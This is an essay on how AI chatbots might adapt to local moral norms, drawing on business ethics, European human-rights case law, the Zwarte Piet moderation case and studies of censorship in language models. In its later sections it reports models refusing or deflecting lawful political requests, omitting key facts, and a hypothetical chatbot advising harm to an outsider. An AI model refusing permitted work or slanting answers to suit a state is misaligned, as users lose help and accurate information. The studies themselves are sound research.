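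In "Incompletely Theorized Agreements" (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that people can agree about what to do without agreeing why. One person may want to protect an endangered species because God made it, and another because it might yield a medicine, but both can support the same law. Stix and Maas (2021) applied this idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They think it suits cases where the underlying disagreement is intractable and the practical problem is urgent, and they credit such agreements with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

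Stix and Maas meant their proposal to help researchers who worry about AI's present harms work with those who worry about more advanced systems, but the method could also work between cultures. Governments that disagree about family life might still agree that no chatbot may help parents break into their adult son's medical records. Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements are brittle, because the parties have agreed only on the rule and have no shared theory to consult when a new case arises. They also warn against agreeing on vague statements such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which hide the disagreement without telling anyone what to do. A certification scheme with named safety tests would be better.

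The most detailed version comes from business ethics. Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee wrote *Ties That Bind* (1999) for managers who work in countries with different customs. They call the universal limits *hypernorms* and look for them where religions, philosophies and cultures converge. Evidence for a hypernorm can include global industry standards and the laws of many countries, and two kinds of evidence are enough to presume that a principle is one. Within these limits, each community has *moral free space* to make its own norms. A norm counts only if most members approve of it and follow it, and those who object are free to leave.

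Donaldson and Dunfee also give rules of thumb for conflicts between communities. A community's own norms govern dealings that take place wholly inside it and do no serious harm to anyone else. In other cases, priority tends to go to the norms of larger communities, to norms that the economic system depends on, and to precise norms over vague ones. On this view, the custom of giving a teacher tea belongs to moral free space. If there is a hypernorm against corruption, it rules out paying for marks, however many families approve of the practice. The preference for larger communities is harder to accept, because speakers of Sango would lose almost every conflict with speakers of English.

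*Position* sets a minimum standard, which it calls a floor, based on what people want from AI when they think about it carefully. This often differs from what they reward in the moment. The objective is *competence*, or solving the user's actual problem. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are constraints that a system may not violate to solve the problem better. A system may adapt its language and default assumptions to the user. It may also adapt its recommendations where people weigh legitimate values differently, as long as it respects the floor. The paternity dispute is presumably such a case, and *Position* recommends presenting the range of reasonable views rather than imposing one.

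Its rules for conflicts are unusually specific. If no answer satisfies every constraint, the system should refuse. If a law requires a provider to omit information, as the European "right to be forgotten" does, the provider should read the law as narrowly as it can and disclose the omission where that is legal. Laws that compel false statements are worse, because no answer can be both lawful and honest. A model can often avoid this conflict by declining to discuss the subject. If the law also forbids declining, the provider has to obey or leave the market.

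### A court that makes room for local morals

The European Court of Human Rights has spent decades applying minimum standards across countries with different morals. It enforces the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds more than forty countries. The treaty protects freedom of expression and private life, but it lets states restrict them when "necessary in a democratic society" for certain purposes, including the protection of morals. The court gives states some latitude in judging what is necessary, known as the *margin of appreciation*.

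The leading case is *Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976). Richard Handyside published an English edition of a Danish book, *The Little Red Schoolbook*, for readers between twelve and eighteen. Its information was mostly accurate, but an English court held that parts of it, especially on sex, would tend to "deprave and corrupt" children. The authorities seized and later destroyed hundreds of copies. Handyside pointed out that the book circulated freely in most of the treaty's member states, and that nobody in Scotland had been convicted over it.

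The court ruled against him by thirteen votes to one. It found no "uniform European conception of morals" in the laws of the member states, and thought national authorities were generally better placed than international judges to know what morals required in their own countries. Because the treaty permits restrictions but never requires them, other countries' tolerance of the book did not prove that England's ban was unnecessary.

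The court said that the margin "goes hand in hand with a European supervision" and that it would make the final ruling itself. A state must show that its restriction meets a pressing social need and is proportionate to its aim, and the court checks whether the state's reasons are relevant and sufficient. In this case, it took account of the readers' ages and noted that the authorities had let a revised edition circulate.

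The same test led to the opposite result in the court's *Case of Dudgeon v. the United Kingdom* (1981). Sex between men was still a crime in Northern Ireland, although England and Scotland had legalised it for consenting adults in private. In 1976, police searching Jeffrey Dudgeon's house for drugs took his letters and diaries, then questioned him about his sex life for four and a half hours. They never brought him to trial, but the court held that the law's mere existence interfered with his private life.

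The government replied that people in Northern Ireland were more religious and conservative than people in Great Britain, and that many of them sincerely believed reform would damage society. The court accepted that this was partly true and that it was relevant. But it held that the width of the margin depends on the activity being restricted as well as on the aim of the restriction. Because the law concerned "a most intimate aspect of private life", the government needed particularly serious reasons to justify it.

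The European Court of Human Rights found that the United Kingdom did not have strong enough reasons to criminalise sex between consenting men in Northern Ireland. The great majority of member states no longer thought such a law necessary. Northern Ireland's authorities had stopped prosecuting consenting men over 21, and no one had shown that this harmed public morals. The court concluded, by fifteen votes to four, that other people's shock or disapproval could not by itself justify criminal penalties. It left the age of consent to the national authorities, and said that decriminalising an act did not imply approving of it. The Council of Europe's *Dudgeon v. the United Kingdom* describes the judgment as transforming the law in Northern Ireland and beyond.

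These cases show that local morals can count as a reason without deciding the case, and that consensus among states can narrow the margin. A state needs stronger reasons to differ once most states treat a question the same way, while the court usually allows more latitude when states disagree. The court looks for consensus in national laws rather than opinion polls, and does not require it to be unanimous.

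Only some rights come with this margin. *Increasingly marginal appreciation of the margin-of-appreciation doctrine* associates it with rights that the treaty lets states restrict, such as private life, expression and assembly. The treaty does not let states restrict the ban on torture and degrading punishment. In *Tyrer v. the United Kingdom* (1978), the Isle of Man defended birching young offenders by pointing to strong local support. The court still held that birching was degrading, and remarked that people might think it a good deterrent precisely because it was degrading.

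### Does the margin make rights inconsistent?

Most countries allowed *The Little Red Schoolbook*, but this did not help Handyside in the way that the legality of sex between men in most countries helped Dudgeon. Critics see such differences as arbitrary. In *Margin of appreciation, consensus, and universal standards* (1999), the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti argued that the margin is at odds with the universality of human rights and invites double standards. He was most concerned about minorities, who cannot rely on national politics to protect them because the majority outvotes them. He thought an international court should not defer to the majority's institutions when the majority restricts a minority's rights. Consensus among states does not solve this problem, because the same minority may be unpopular in most of them.

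George Letsas argued in "Two Concepts of the Margin of Appreciation" (2006) that the European Court of Human Rights uses "margin of appreciation" for two different ideas. Sometimes it means only that a right has limits, because other people's interests matter too. At other times it means that an international court should leave a decision to the state. Moving from the first idea to the second is dangerous because the court may then let a restriction stand without deciding whether it violates anyone's rights. Letsas also objected to counting how many states share a view, since it makes little sense to ask what most governments think if rights protect people from the majority's moral disapproval.

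Legg (2010) describes similar complaints that deference betrays the universality of human rights, but defends the practice. On his account, a court that defers gives extra weight to a state's reasons because the state has some advantage, such as democratic legitimacy or expertise, but still weighs those reasons against the right. Others defend using consensus as evidence, because an answer that many similar countries reached independently is more likely to be a good one. This defence is weaker where countries copied each other or share a prejudice.

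A simpler reply is that a universal right, like a universal principle about teachers' gifts, can have different consequences in different places. Handyside's readers were children, while Dudgeon's partners were consenting adults. That relevant difference can be stated without naming a country, so the two judgments are compatible with a single rule. But this does not answer the complaint about predictability. In *A, B and C v. Ireland* (2010), most member states allowed abortion on wider grounds than Ireland did, but the court gave Ireland a broad margin, partly because of the Irish people's moral views. If consensus narrows the margin in some cases but not in others, people cannot easily tell beforehand what the minimum requires.

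A provider could borrow the court's method by letting a local office depart from general policy based on the office's own evidence about local conditions, and by requiring stronger reasons when a departure affects someone's intimate life. It could also publish the reasons and review them centrally. But the provider would be reviewing its own conduct, whereas the court is independent of the states it judges. The method also works best when one option clearly restricts a right more than the other. Neither paternity verdict does, because siding with the parents pressures the girlfriend to take a test, and siding with her pressures the parents to pay.

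### Living together without agreeing

Most of these approaches look for points on which people already agree or could come to agree. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) advise against relying on such agreement. They think that much work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, assumes that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on one ethics. They call this assumption the *axiom of rational convergence* and compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry.

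Leibo and colleagues propose to do without the axiom, because many moral disagreements persist among educated, well-informed people. They think societies stay together through courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise. People may obey a ruling they dislike because they respect the process, fear the police or find that obeying suits them. Leibo and colleagues doubt that even questions of fact escape such disagreement, since communities differ about what counts as good evidence. This goes too far for accountability. A forum has little chance of holding anyone to account if it cannot call it false to describe Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist. Leibo and colleagues do accept that better information can resolve some disagreements.

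Instead of alignment with human values, they want AI systems to behave *appropriately*. In their 2024 work, Leibo and colleagues describe appropriateness as what guides people's conduct, dress and speech in a particular setting. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be quite wrong for a customer-service assistant. A system built for every setting has to suit the least forgiving one, which they think is why chatbots are often so bland. Their 2025 paper therefore proposes many specialised systems and four principles for designing them:

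1. *Contextual grounding*: systems should have information about their surroundings, such as the region, people's social roles and local holidays.
2. *Community customization*: communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, within the limits of the wider society.
3. *Continual adaptation*: systems should keep learning from people's approval and disapproval as norms change.
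4. *Polycentric governance*: users, app developers, platforms and regulators should share authority over what is appropriate, with overlapping but defined roles.

Contextual grounding would help a chatbot that advises a teacher by telling it which town the school is in. But it requires personal data and, as the authors admit, would need strong privacy protections. Continual adaptation is more troubling because it is hard to keep a record of a system that never stops learning. In the town where families pay for marks, the chatbot would also learn from their approval to recommend payment. Only the "limits of the wider society" could prevent this, so it matters a great deal who sets them.

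Polycentric governance, an idea associated with the political economist Elinor Ostrom, divides authority among many independent centres. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) claims that overlapping jurisdictions can learn sooner what works locally by trying different rules, and that many centres are harder to capture than one. These claims are plausible, but the paper presents them as part of a research agenda and says that people still need standard measures to compare such experiments.

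### Harm that crosses communities

Imagine a religious association that customises a chatbot for its members. Two parents ask it how to stop their adult daughter from marrying outside the faith. The chatbot suggests sending a damaging story about her fiancé to his employer in another country. They do, and he loses his job. He is not a member and had no part in setting the association's norms, and the regulator in his country has never heard of the association.

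Leibo and colleagues think that communities can promote their norms beyond their own members. Environmental groups, for example, lobby for laws that bind industries with other priorities. Leibo and colleagues rely on courts and negotiation to manage the resulting friction, but they do not say who would be accountable to the fiancé. Sharing authority among users, developers, platforms and regulators could make his position worse, because each could refer him to another.

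Under Donaldson and Dunfee's first rule of thumb, the association's norms may govern dealings between its members, but they give it no defence against an outsider whom it has seriously harmed. As a deployer, the association should answer for its instructions, but the provider should also answer for failing to block advice that would be unacceptable in any community. For this to work, the fiancé needs a forum in his own country with power over at least one of them.

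*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) also treats conflicts between communities' values as a problem for institutions, which improving the model alone cannot solve. It mentions review boards, regulators, standards bodies and liability rules. Liability rules seem particularly suited to the fiancé's case, because he could claim compensation for his lost job without first persuading the association to change its views on marriage.

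The appropriateness framework may also need a fixed minimum after all. Leibo and colleagues say that if many specialised systems share one base model, its provider would maintain "fundamental safety guardrails" while others adapt the rest. One company would then set shared limits for every community that uses its model. Leibo and colleagues could reply that the guardrails are a practical arrangement, not a universal truth, but they would be just as binding on a community that wanted to remove one.

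*Positive Alignment*, which shares an author and the four principles with the 2025 paper, gives a reason for dividing authority this way. It argues that some central direction is perhaps compatible with preventing harm, but not with helping people flourish. Knowledge of what makes a life go well is spread among the people living it, and any central attempt to define a good life ends in paternalism or authoritarianism. The paper therefore proposes a choice of base models and an open market in ways of adapting them, where a parent might, for example, buy a homeschooling package from a charity. Governments could set broad goals and license private regulators to check whether systems meet them.

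This middle position is attractive, but people disagree about where safety ends and flourishing begins. When a gay man asks a chatbot whether to come out to his family, one government may see advice that helps him live well, and another may see a danger to public morals. Whoever classifies such questions as matters of safety can bring them under central control. *Positive Alignment* also asks who is owed accountability if a system meant to promote flourishing fails some groups, but leaves the question for future research. A market in values lets dissatisfied customers leave, but the fiancé has no such recourse because he was never a customer.

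### Too thin to guide

A minimum that everyone can accept may include too little to settle the cases people argue about. *Position* names several practices that it says a system should not endorse merely because local majorities do, and these are good test cases. It reports that corporal punishment at home is lawful in over 130 jurisdictions, that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide believe such punishment is necessary, and that 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex activity.

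It isn't clear how accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness would exclude support for these practices. Accuracy helps somewhat, because a chatbot that advises a parent about smacking would have to report the evidence that it harms children. But the chatbot could report this honestly and then explain how parents in that country usually smack their children. Lawfulness might even count against helping the gay man. *Position* says lawfulness means predictable and impersonal rules rather than obedience to every statute, but a government could enforce a ban on gay relationships predictably and impersonally. The European court needed a further principle to protect Dudgeon, namely that people's intimate lives deserve special protection from the state.

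Even a thin minimum excludes a good deal, including the false description of Liu Xiaobo and advice to pay for marks. The greater danger is that people will treat everything above it as beyond criticism. Most of these minimums would allow both paternity verdicts, since neither involves torture, tyranny or an obvious lie. The provider should still give a reason for the difference between the verdicts, because moral free space is room for communities to have different norms, not a justification for a model to switch between them arbitrarily.

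### One culture's values under a universal name

The opposite complaint is that the minimum is not universal. Leibo and colleagues, drawing on Walzer, argue that attempts to write down neutral principles always import assumptions from their designers' thick morality. In 1947, the American Anthropological Association similarly warned the United Nations that its planned declaration of human rights might express only the values of Western Europe and America.

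The history of that declaration gives some support to both sides. The Chinese philosopher P. C. Chang and the Lebanese philosopher Charles Malik helped draft it, and the Indian delegate Hansa Mehta persuaded the drafters to replace "all men" with "all human beings" in its first article. In 1948, 48 countries voted for it and none against, but much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote. Eight countries abstained, including Saudi Arabia and South Africa, whose government was then building apartheid. A government's refusal to accept a limit is therefore poor evidence that the limit is foreign to its people.

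*Position* concedes that its minimum standards come from a particular tradition, but argues that their origin matters less than how people can check them. People can check accuracy against the facts, competence against results, honesty against what the speaker believes, and lawfulness against whether officials apply rules predictably. A view about gender roles has no such external test, so designers could only ask what people prefer.

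This reply is convincing for accuracy but less so for competence, because someone has to choose which results count. *Position* notes that one could judge educational advice by its effect on earnings, autonomy or social cohesion, and leaves the choice to the user. An external test also cannot show how much honesty should matter when it conflicts with other values. In some countries, relatives expect to hear a fatal diagnosis before the patient does and may keep it from him. *Position* would let a medical chatbot choose its emphasis and timing with care, but would not let it tell the patient that he will recover. That seems a good rule, but a family that puts the patient's peace of mind first is not making a factual error.

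The two objections are hard to answer together, because each addition that makes a provider's minimum more useful, such as a right to a private life, also gives more people a reason to call it foreign. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) argues that affected communities should help define the criteria for judging AI systems, and that institutions should keep disagreement visible and allow revision. *Position* similarly recommends that providers publish each version of the minimum with reasons and let people challenge it. Neither procedure would make a limit culturally neutral, but people who reject it would at least know where to direct their objections.

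The European court has an advantage over AI providers, because the United Kingdom had signed the treaty under which Dudgeon brought his case. People in Chengdu have signed nothing comparable with a company in California. Still, Dudgeon himself lived in Belfast and did not share the morals that his government cited as local, so it would be a mistake to describe the judgment as Europe's values overriding Northern Ireland's.

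## Who decides what a culture's norms are

A provider that adapts its chatbot to local norms needs a description of those norms. Such descriptions are often disputed, as the British government's account of Northern Irish morals was in Dudgeon's case.

An accountability forum can check a provider's excuse that it followed the local norm only if the forum knows where the provider got that norm.

### Which group counts

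Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to have an abortion. Her religion teaches that it would be, but most people in her country disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a case like this as a problem for metaethical relativists, who must say which group's values are correct for her. A provider that promises to respect her culture has the same problem even if relativism is false. Learning more about her doesn't help much, because she also has an ethnicity, a class and a generation, and each may have its own norms.

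According to the encyclopedia, there also seems to be "no objective map of the world" dividing it into the groups whose values count, and choosing the group is itself a moral question. If a chatbot treats the woman as a Catholic rather than as a citizen, that choice largely determines its answer to her.

Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, points out that anthropologists developed many of their most influential concepts while classifying peoples for colonial administrators, and often imposed categories that those peoples would not have chosen. She thinks AI developers are now roughly where anthropologists were in 1920, confident in their methods and largely unaware of how their classifications affect people.

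Cultures also change, partly by borrowing from each other. Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, criticises writers on AI ethics for treating cultures as static, either as closed moral systems or as differences to accommodate within a universal scheme. Younas proposes that cultures create ethical norms together through dialogue, and finds signs of this in more than 100 sets of AI principles from around the world, which converge on values such as fairness and transparency.

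The complaint is sound, but this evidence for the alternative is weak. Governments, companies and research institutions wrote those principles, often echoing one another, and Younas accepts that "fairness" may mean equity in one tradition, social harmony in another and divine justice in a third. Still, if norms change, any statement of a local norm needs a date and someone to update it.

Even when everyone agrees which group counts, a dissident may be right and the majority wrong. Relativists could say that a society's real standards are those its reasonable and well-informed members would accept. But then it is unclear why reasonable and well-informed outsiders should not count too. They could instead say that the standards are those its members have agreed to follow. But if a few members held most of the power, the others may have agreed out of prudence, and a dissident can fairly deny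 that such an agreement binds her.

A chatbot can avoid part of this problem by saying "Most people in your town would disapprove" instead of "This is wrong in your culture." The first is a factual claim that a dissident can accept and still act against, while the second suggests that the majority has settled the matter.

### Harm inside a protected group

The religious association seriously harmed an outsider when its chatbot helped two parents get their daughter's fiancé sacked, but the daughter herself belongs to the association. Under Donaldson and Dunfee's rules of thumb, the community's own norms would normally govern how it treats her, unless a universal limit forbids that treatment.

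*Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, by the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin, is concerned with people like the daughter. Okin saw a tension between the feminist aim of equality for women and the multiculturalist aim of preserving disadvantaged or endangered cultural groups. States sometimes pursue the second aim through *group rights*, such as letting a minority apply its own family law. Okin argued that many of the minorities claiming such rights are more patriarchal than the society around them, so giving power to the group means giving it to the men who run it. These men exercise much of their control over women at home, where a government that looks only for formal discrimination will not find it.

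One of Okin's examples was polygamy in France. During the 1980s, the French government quietly let immigrant men bring several wives into the country. When journalists eventually interviewed the wives, the women said they had found polygamy barely tolerable in Africa and unbearable in crowded French flats. Okin concluded that nobody should negotiate group rights without women present, especially young women, since older women often help enforce the rules.

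Will Kymlicka, a leading defender of group rights, replied that feminism and multiculturalism are allies because both seek a fuller equality than identical legal rights provide. The Hedgehog Review's *Women and Moral Diversity* says he assumes the two are easy to reconcile. He would protect a minority against outside pressures that threaten, for example, its land or language, but would not let it restrict its own members' basic liberties. In *Susan Okin Responds*, Okin accepted that Kymlicka shared her concern but thought no existing form of multiculturalism took it seriously enough. She added that special rights for women do not give powerful women control over weaker ones, whereas cultural group rights often reinforce hierarchies.

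Other critics thought Okin had paid too little attention to the discrimination minorities face from outsiders. The sociologist Saskia Sassen, in *Culture Beyond Gender*, noted that men and women in a minority may both feel oppressed by the wider society. Reducing that discrimination might weaken the demand for group rights and help women fight the norms that oppress them. A related reply is that when a state has long mistreated a group, its attempts to reform the group are a further injustice, and may lead members to defend the practices the state wants to change.

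These replies are stronger against governments than against AI providers. A chatbot that tells the daughter she may legally marry whom she likes does not force her community to change, and she can ignore what it says. But if the association's leaders write the chatbot's instructions and it presents their views to her as "our norms", the chatbot gives them something like the control that Okin feared. A provider could learn from the French case to consult the people a norm burdens as well as those who enforce it.

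### Four sources of a norm

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz described cockfights in Bali on which men bet large sums. As Schmer-Galunder retells it, the fights were illegal, the men who took part were often the most respected in the community, and women could not participate. If a provider had asked about Balinese norms, the government would have said that cockfighting was forbidden, local leaders would have said that it was central to village life, and the provider would not have learned from either what the women thought.

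**National surveys** are the source researchers use most. A good survey reaches people who would never write to an AI company, and it gives a dissident's answer the same weight as an elder's. But turning the results into an instruction for a model can leave out minority views. If 60 per cent of a country's people side with the parents in a family dispute and the model adopts that view, all of its users there get the same answer, and the view of the other 40 per cent is not represented.

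Survey questions are also general. Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, argue that surveys are imperfect proxies because people's values depend on the particular AI system and its purpose. For example, marginalised communities sometimes trust medical AI more than expected. A person who values family loyalty may still not want a chatbot to take her parents' side.

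Matching a survey is also weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere. Bravansky and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer 72 questions as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would. It almost always picked an option when it had to choose between two, but when it had to write something longer, such as an editorial, they could not classify 29 to 40 per cent of its answers as favouring either option. The study tested one model on one task, but most people use chatbots for something closer to writing an editorial than to choosing between two options. Only the researchers who run a survey can correct it, usually by running it again years later, and respondents cannot appeal.

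**Governments** can state the law, which a chatbot needs to know anyway. An elected government has some claim to speak for the majority but less to speak for minorities, and a government that nobody can vote out may not even speak for the majority. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, distinguishes cultural differences from political ideologies such as nationalism, and warns that politicians may use ethical principles to support nationalist stories. Outside democracies, there may be nobody who can correct a government's account of local norms. In a democracy, voters and courts can, though Dudgeon had to go to an international court.

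**Community bodies**, such as religious councils and residents' associations, know implicit norms that surveys don't cover. Schmer-Galunder wants to give affected communities the authority to interpret their own values, because technical skill does not qualify machine-learning researchers to interpret other people's. This is a good reason not to leave the job to engineers, but someone has to speak for the community, and if the provider chooses that person, it largely decides the norm. Community bodies often leave out women, the young, and people who have quietly stopped believing. Members can correct these bodies if they can vote for new leaders or dissent without being punished, but a daughter in a residents' association, for example, probably can't do either.

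Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, favour taking norms from **the individual user**. They object to using race, religion or nationality as a stand-in for culture, and want models to produce *thick outputs*, which are answers that reflect what something means to the people involved. The idea comes from Geertz, who pointed out that a twitch and a wink are the same movement of the eyelid but mean very different things. They argue that a model can give such an answer only if it has learned about a suitably narrow cultural context, can express nuance, and responds to the context and intentions in the user's own words.

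Orlowski and colleagues conclude that whether an answer fits a culture depends on the particular conversation, so a high score on a cultural test does not make a model suitable for, say, Singapore. They recommend feedback from diverse users and ethnographic research, which means studying how people use the system. These methods make auditing slower, but an auditor could still check whether the model relied on what a user said or made guesses based on her name.

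Users are also the quickest to correct a mistake. The woman asking about abortion can say that she left the Church years ago, and the chatbot can change its answer at once. But the answer often affects other people too. When the parents in the association ask for advice, their description of the family's norms leaves out their daughter's, and in the paternity case the girlfriend isn't in the conversation.

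A provider will probably need all four sources for different purposes. For example, it could take the law from governments, learn from surveys and community bodies how people are likely to react, and let users state their own commitments. If it published which source it used for each purpose, a person who thought a norm was wrong would at least know whom to challenge.

### A Dutch tradition and a global rule

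Facebook (now Meta) faced a dispute over a national tradition in the Netherlands. Each winter, Dutch children celebrate the arrival of Sinterklaas, or Saint Nicholas, and his helpers, each called Zwarte Piet ("Black Pete"). White people have traditionally played the helpers with blackened faces and Afro wigs.

In August 2020, Facebook banned caricatures of Black people in blackface everywhere, except in posts that condemned the practice or raised awareness of it. That December, a Dutch user posted a 17-second video of a child meeting Sinterklaas and two Piets, with a caption that included "happy child!" The video had fewer than 1,000 views. Another user in the Netherlands reported it, and Facebook removed it the next day as hate speech. The user who posted it appealed, saying that the video was for their child and that "the color does not matter".

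A majority of the Oversight Board upheld the removal in *Depiction of Zwarte Piet* (2021). The Board accepted that many Dutch people enjoy the tradition without racist intent, and that posting about it could count as taking part in the country's cultural life. But the majority gave great weight to the experiences of Black people in the Netherlands. The Dutch Ombudsman for Children had found that portrayals of Zwarte Piet can contribute to bullying and exclusion. Some Black children reportedly felt unsafe at home during the festival and were afraid to go to school.

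The majority thought that letting such posts accumulate on Facebook would create a degrading environment for Black people, though they did not argue that this one video had hurt anyone. They considered warning labels too weak, and judging each user's intentions impractical on such a large platform. It also mattered to them that the rule did not affect versions of Piet without blackface, so the family could adapt the tradition and still share it.

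The minority did not think the evidence linked posts like this one to the harm. They argued that a rule based on cumulative harm is hard to distinguish from one that protects people from being offended, and wanted a narrower rule. They also criticised how Facebook had made the existing rule. The company had consulted more than 60 stakeholders, but had not shown how much of this consultation took place in countries that celebrate Sinterklaas. They worried that Facebook might distort or even replace Dutch society's own debate.

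All the Board's members agreed that the removal could seem unfair, because Facebook had told the user only that the post was hate speech, not that it broke the rule on blackface. The Board recommended that Facebook always tell users which rule it is enforcing and link the blackface rule to the reasons for it. According to Facebook's *Oversight Board Selects Case on Depiction of Zwarte Piet* (2021), the company responded to one of these non-binding recommendations by adding a definition of hate speech to its published policy.

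The majority was right not to decide by asking what most Dutch people think, since that would have let those who enjoy the tradition outvote the children it frightens. A foreign company also did not simply overrule the Dutch, because the ombudsman and the user who reported the video were part of the same national debate as the family. But the minority's complaint about procedure is also strong. The Board itself noted that human rights law would generally not let a state ban blackface outright, so a private company was restricting more speech than the Dutch parliament could.

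A chatbot has options that Facebook lacked. If a parent asks for help with a Zwarte Piet costume, it can explain why many Black people in the Netherlands object to blackface and suggest one of the newer versions.

### A people's norms and a state's demands

Dutch people could at least argue about Zwarte Piet in public. Where a state controls what people may publish, a provider can easily mistake the state's demands for the people's norms.

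Filtering out official websites would not solve this problem. Of the Chinese training documents that Waight and colleagues matched to state-coordinated news, only 12 per cent came from a known government or news site. The rest were spread across other sites, where they could pass for ordinary people's writing. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 political questions in English and Chinese, and had nine assistants compare the answers without knowing which language each prompt was in. On questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3 per cent of the time. On other questions, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt about half the time.

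Omissions are harder to notice than favourable answers. Besides refusing many questions, the Chinese models that Pan and Xu tested sometimes left out the main point. One model answered a question about internet censorship without mentioning the Great Firewall, explaining that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law". A model asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng replied that no official information in China identified him as one. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. Pan and Xu think such gaps most harm people who know little about a subject and are asking in order to learn.

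Refusals also vary by language in models made outside China. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often when asked in Russian about political figures. But Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese than in other languages, and the French model Mistral refused most in Arabic. Their home governments' demands would not explain these patterns. Some apparent refusals occurred only because the model lacked information about the person.

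The effects also reach people the state does not govern. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) found signs of censorship in every model it tested. It warns that AI could expose Chinese speakers abroad to a form of manipulation that would otherwise have harmed mainly people in China.

### Censorship or custom

A provider might defend a model's omission of criticism of Chinese officials as good manners, on the grounds that people in China may dislike public confrontation. If that is the reason, the model should omit criticism of officials elsewhere to the same extent.

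For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, which differed only in the names of the cities and the word for the government. When asked in English, four Chinese models refused 86.1 per cent of the requests about China, 24.0 per cent of those about the foreign democracy and 28.5 per cent of those about the fictional place. One of them, Kimi, drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused the version set in China and directed the user to official channels.

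The same models refused 53.7 per cent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 23.6 per cent of requests merely to express support. The provider might cite a custom of respecting one's own government in particular, but that would not easily explain the difference, since it is hard to think of a custom that forbids a peaceful rally in favour of one's own rulers. A state that fears any independent organising, however, has a reason to discourage such a rally, and earlier research found that Chinese censors target collective action more than criticism. The models also refused 41.7 per cent of requests that only criticised a government, which is more than one would expect from that research.

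General caution is another possible explanation. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested this by comparing how often 19 models complied with requests involving harmless claims and with requests involving claims critical of China, of a kind found in mainstream Western news and human rights reports. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of the harmless requests but only 18 per cent of the critical ones. Claude Opus 5 complied with 70 per cent of the harmless requests and 83 per cent of the critical ones, so its refusals reflect caution about politics in general.

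A model might also refuse because it cannot tell criticism from organising. Liu and colleagues tested this by asking the Chinese models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. Three of the four did so without refusing, and they correctly recognised 95.2 per cent of the requests that only expressed criticism.

The experiment cannot show why the models behave this way. American models also refused 22.9 per cent of the requests about China and almost none of the others, perhaps because they have learned that organising a petition in China can be dangerous. That would be a relevant local fact, but it is a reason to warn the user rather than to refuse without explanation.

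Timing is another clue, because customs rarely change on the day a regulation takes effect. ChatGLM, released before China's 2023 rules on generative AI, refused only 10 per cent of Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese, far fewer than the Chinese models released afterwards. Its academic origins might also explain the difference. A regulator's written instruction to the provider would be much better evidence, and a forum with real power could demand to see it.

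An auditor also has to look for deflections, such as heavy hedging or pointing to official channels, as well as refusals. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the models deflected 23 per cent of the political requests, compared with 2 per cent in English. If people really do avoid a subject by custom, a chatbot can say so and then answer anyone who still wants to know. A provider that forbids even this explanation should have to name people other than officials who would object to it.

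## Tests that separate cultural sensitivity from arbitrary inconsistency

When an AI system behaves differently in two places, an auditor has to work out whether the difference is a cultural adaptation or an arbitrary inconsistency. Seven checks follow from the requirements of consistency, accountability and shared limits.

1. *Relevance.* The difference rests on a fact about the people concerned that matters to the answer and that someone can state without naming the place.
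2. *Fit.* The difference matches norms that those people actually hold, or laws and circumstances they actually live under.
3. *Stability.* The answer for the same people stays the same when someone rephrases or translates the question.
4. *Generality.* The system treats the same condition in the same way wherever it occurs.
5. *Disclosure.* A named party authorised the difference, and users and auditors can find out about it.
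6. *Limits.* The difference stays within the shared limits that no local adaptation may override.
7. *Contest.* The people affected can challenge the difference and get a mistake corrected.

A difference is probably arbitrary if it fails the test of relevance, stability or generality. It may pass all three and still be unacceptable, for example because the provider has hidden it or it harms someone outside the community.

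### Changing one thing at a time

To check stability, an auditor has to keep the user the same and change only the wording of the question. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, did this by telling models the user's nationality and then changing only the language of the question. In their example, a model told that the user is British fails the check because it names Shakespeare when the question is in English and Cervantes when it is in Spanish. A model that gave a Mexican user the typically American answer in every language would pass, but its answer would not fit her, so an auditor has to measure stability and fit separately.

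Some researchers think a model's answer should change with the language. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared the values that models expressed in English and Chinese. It presents the differences as normal, because a model may be adapted to each language's culture, and the many cases with no significant difference as the greater concern. Changing the answer with the language is reasonable when a user writes in Chinese and says nothing about herself, because the language is some evidence of her norms, but it is hardly evidence once she has said that she is British.

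An auditor also has to rule out bad translation. Chupilkin removed individual pairs of statements about the war in Ukraine from the analysis, and the differences between languages remained. A single mistranslated statement therefore cannot have produced them.

### Forms of address

Korean verb endings express how formal the speaker is being, so a car's voice assistant cannot speak Korean without choosing a level of formality. The relevant fact here is the language of the conversation. The case then depends on two tests: the level should suit what Korean drivers expect (fit), and a driver who dislikes it should be able to change it (contest).

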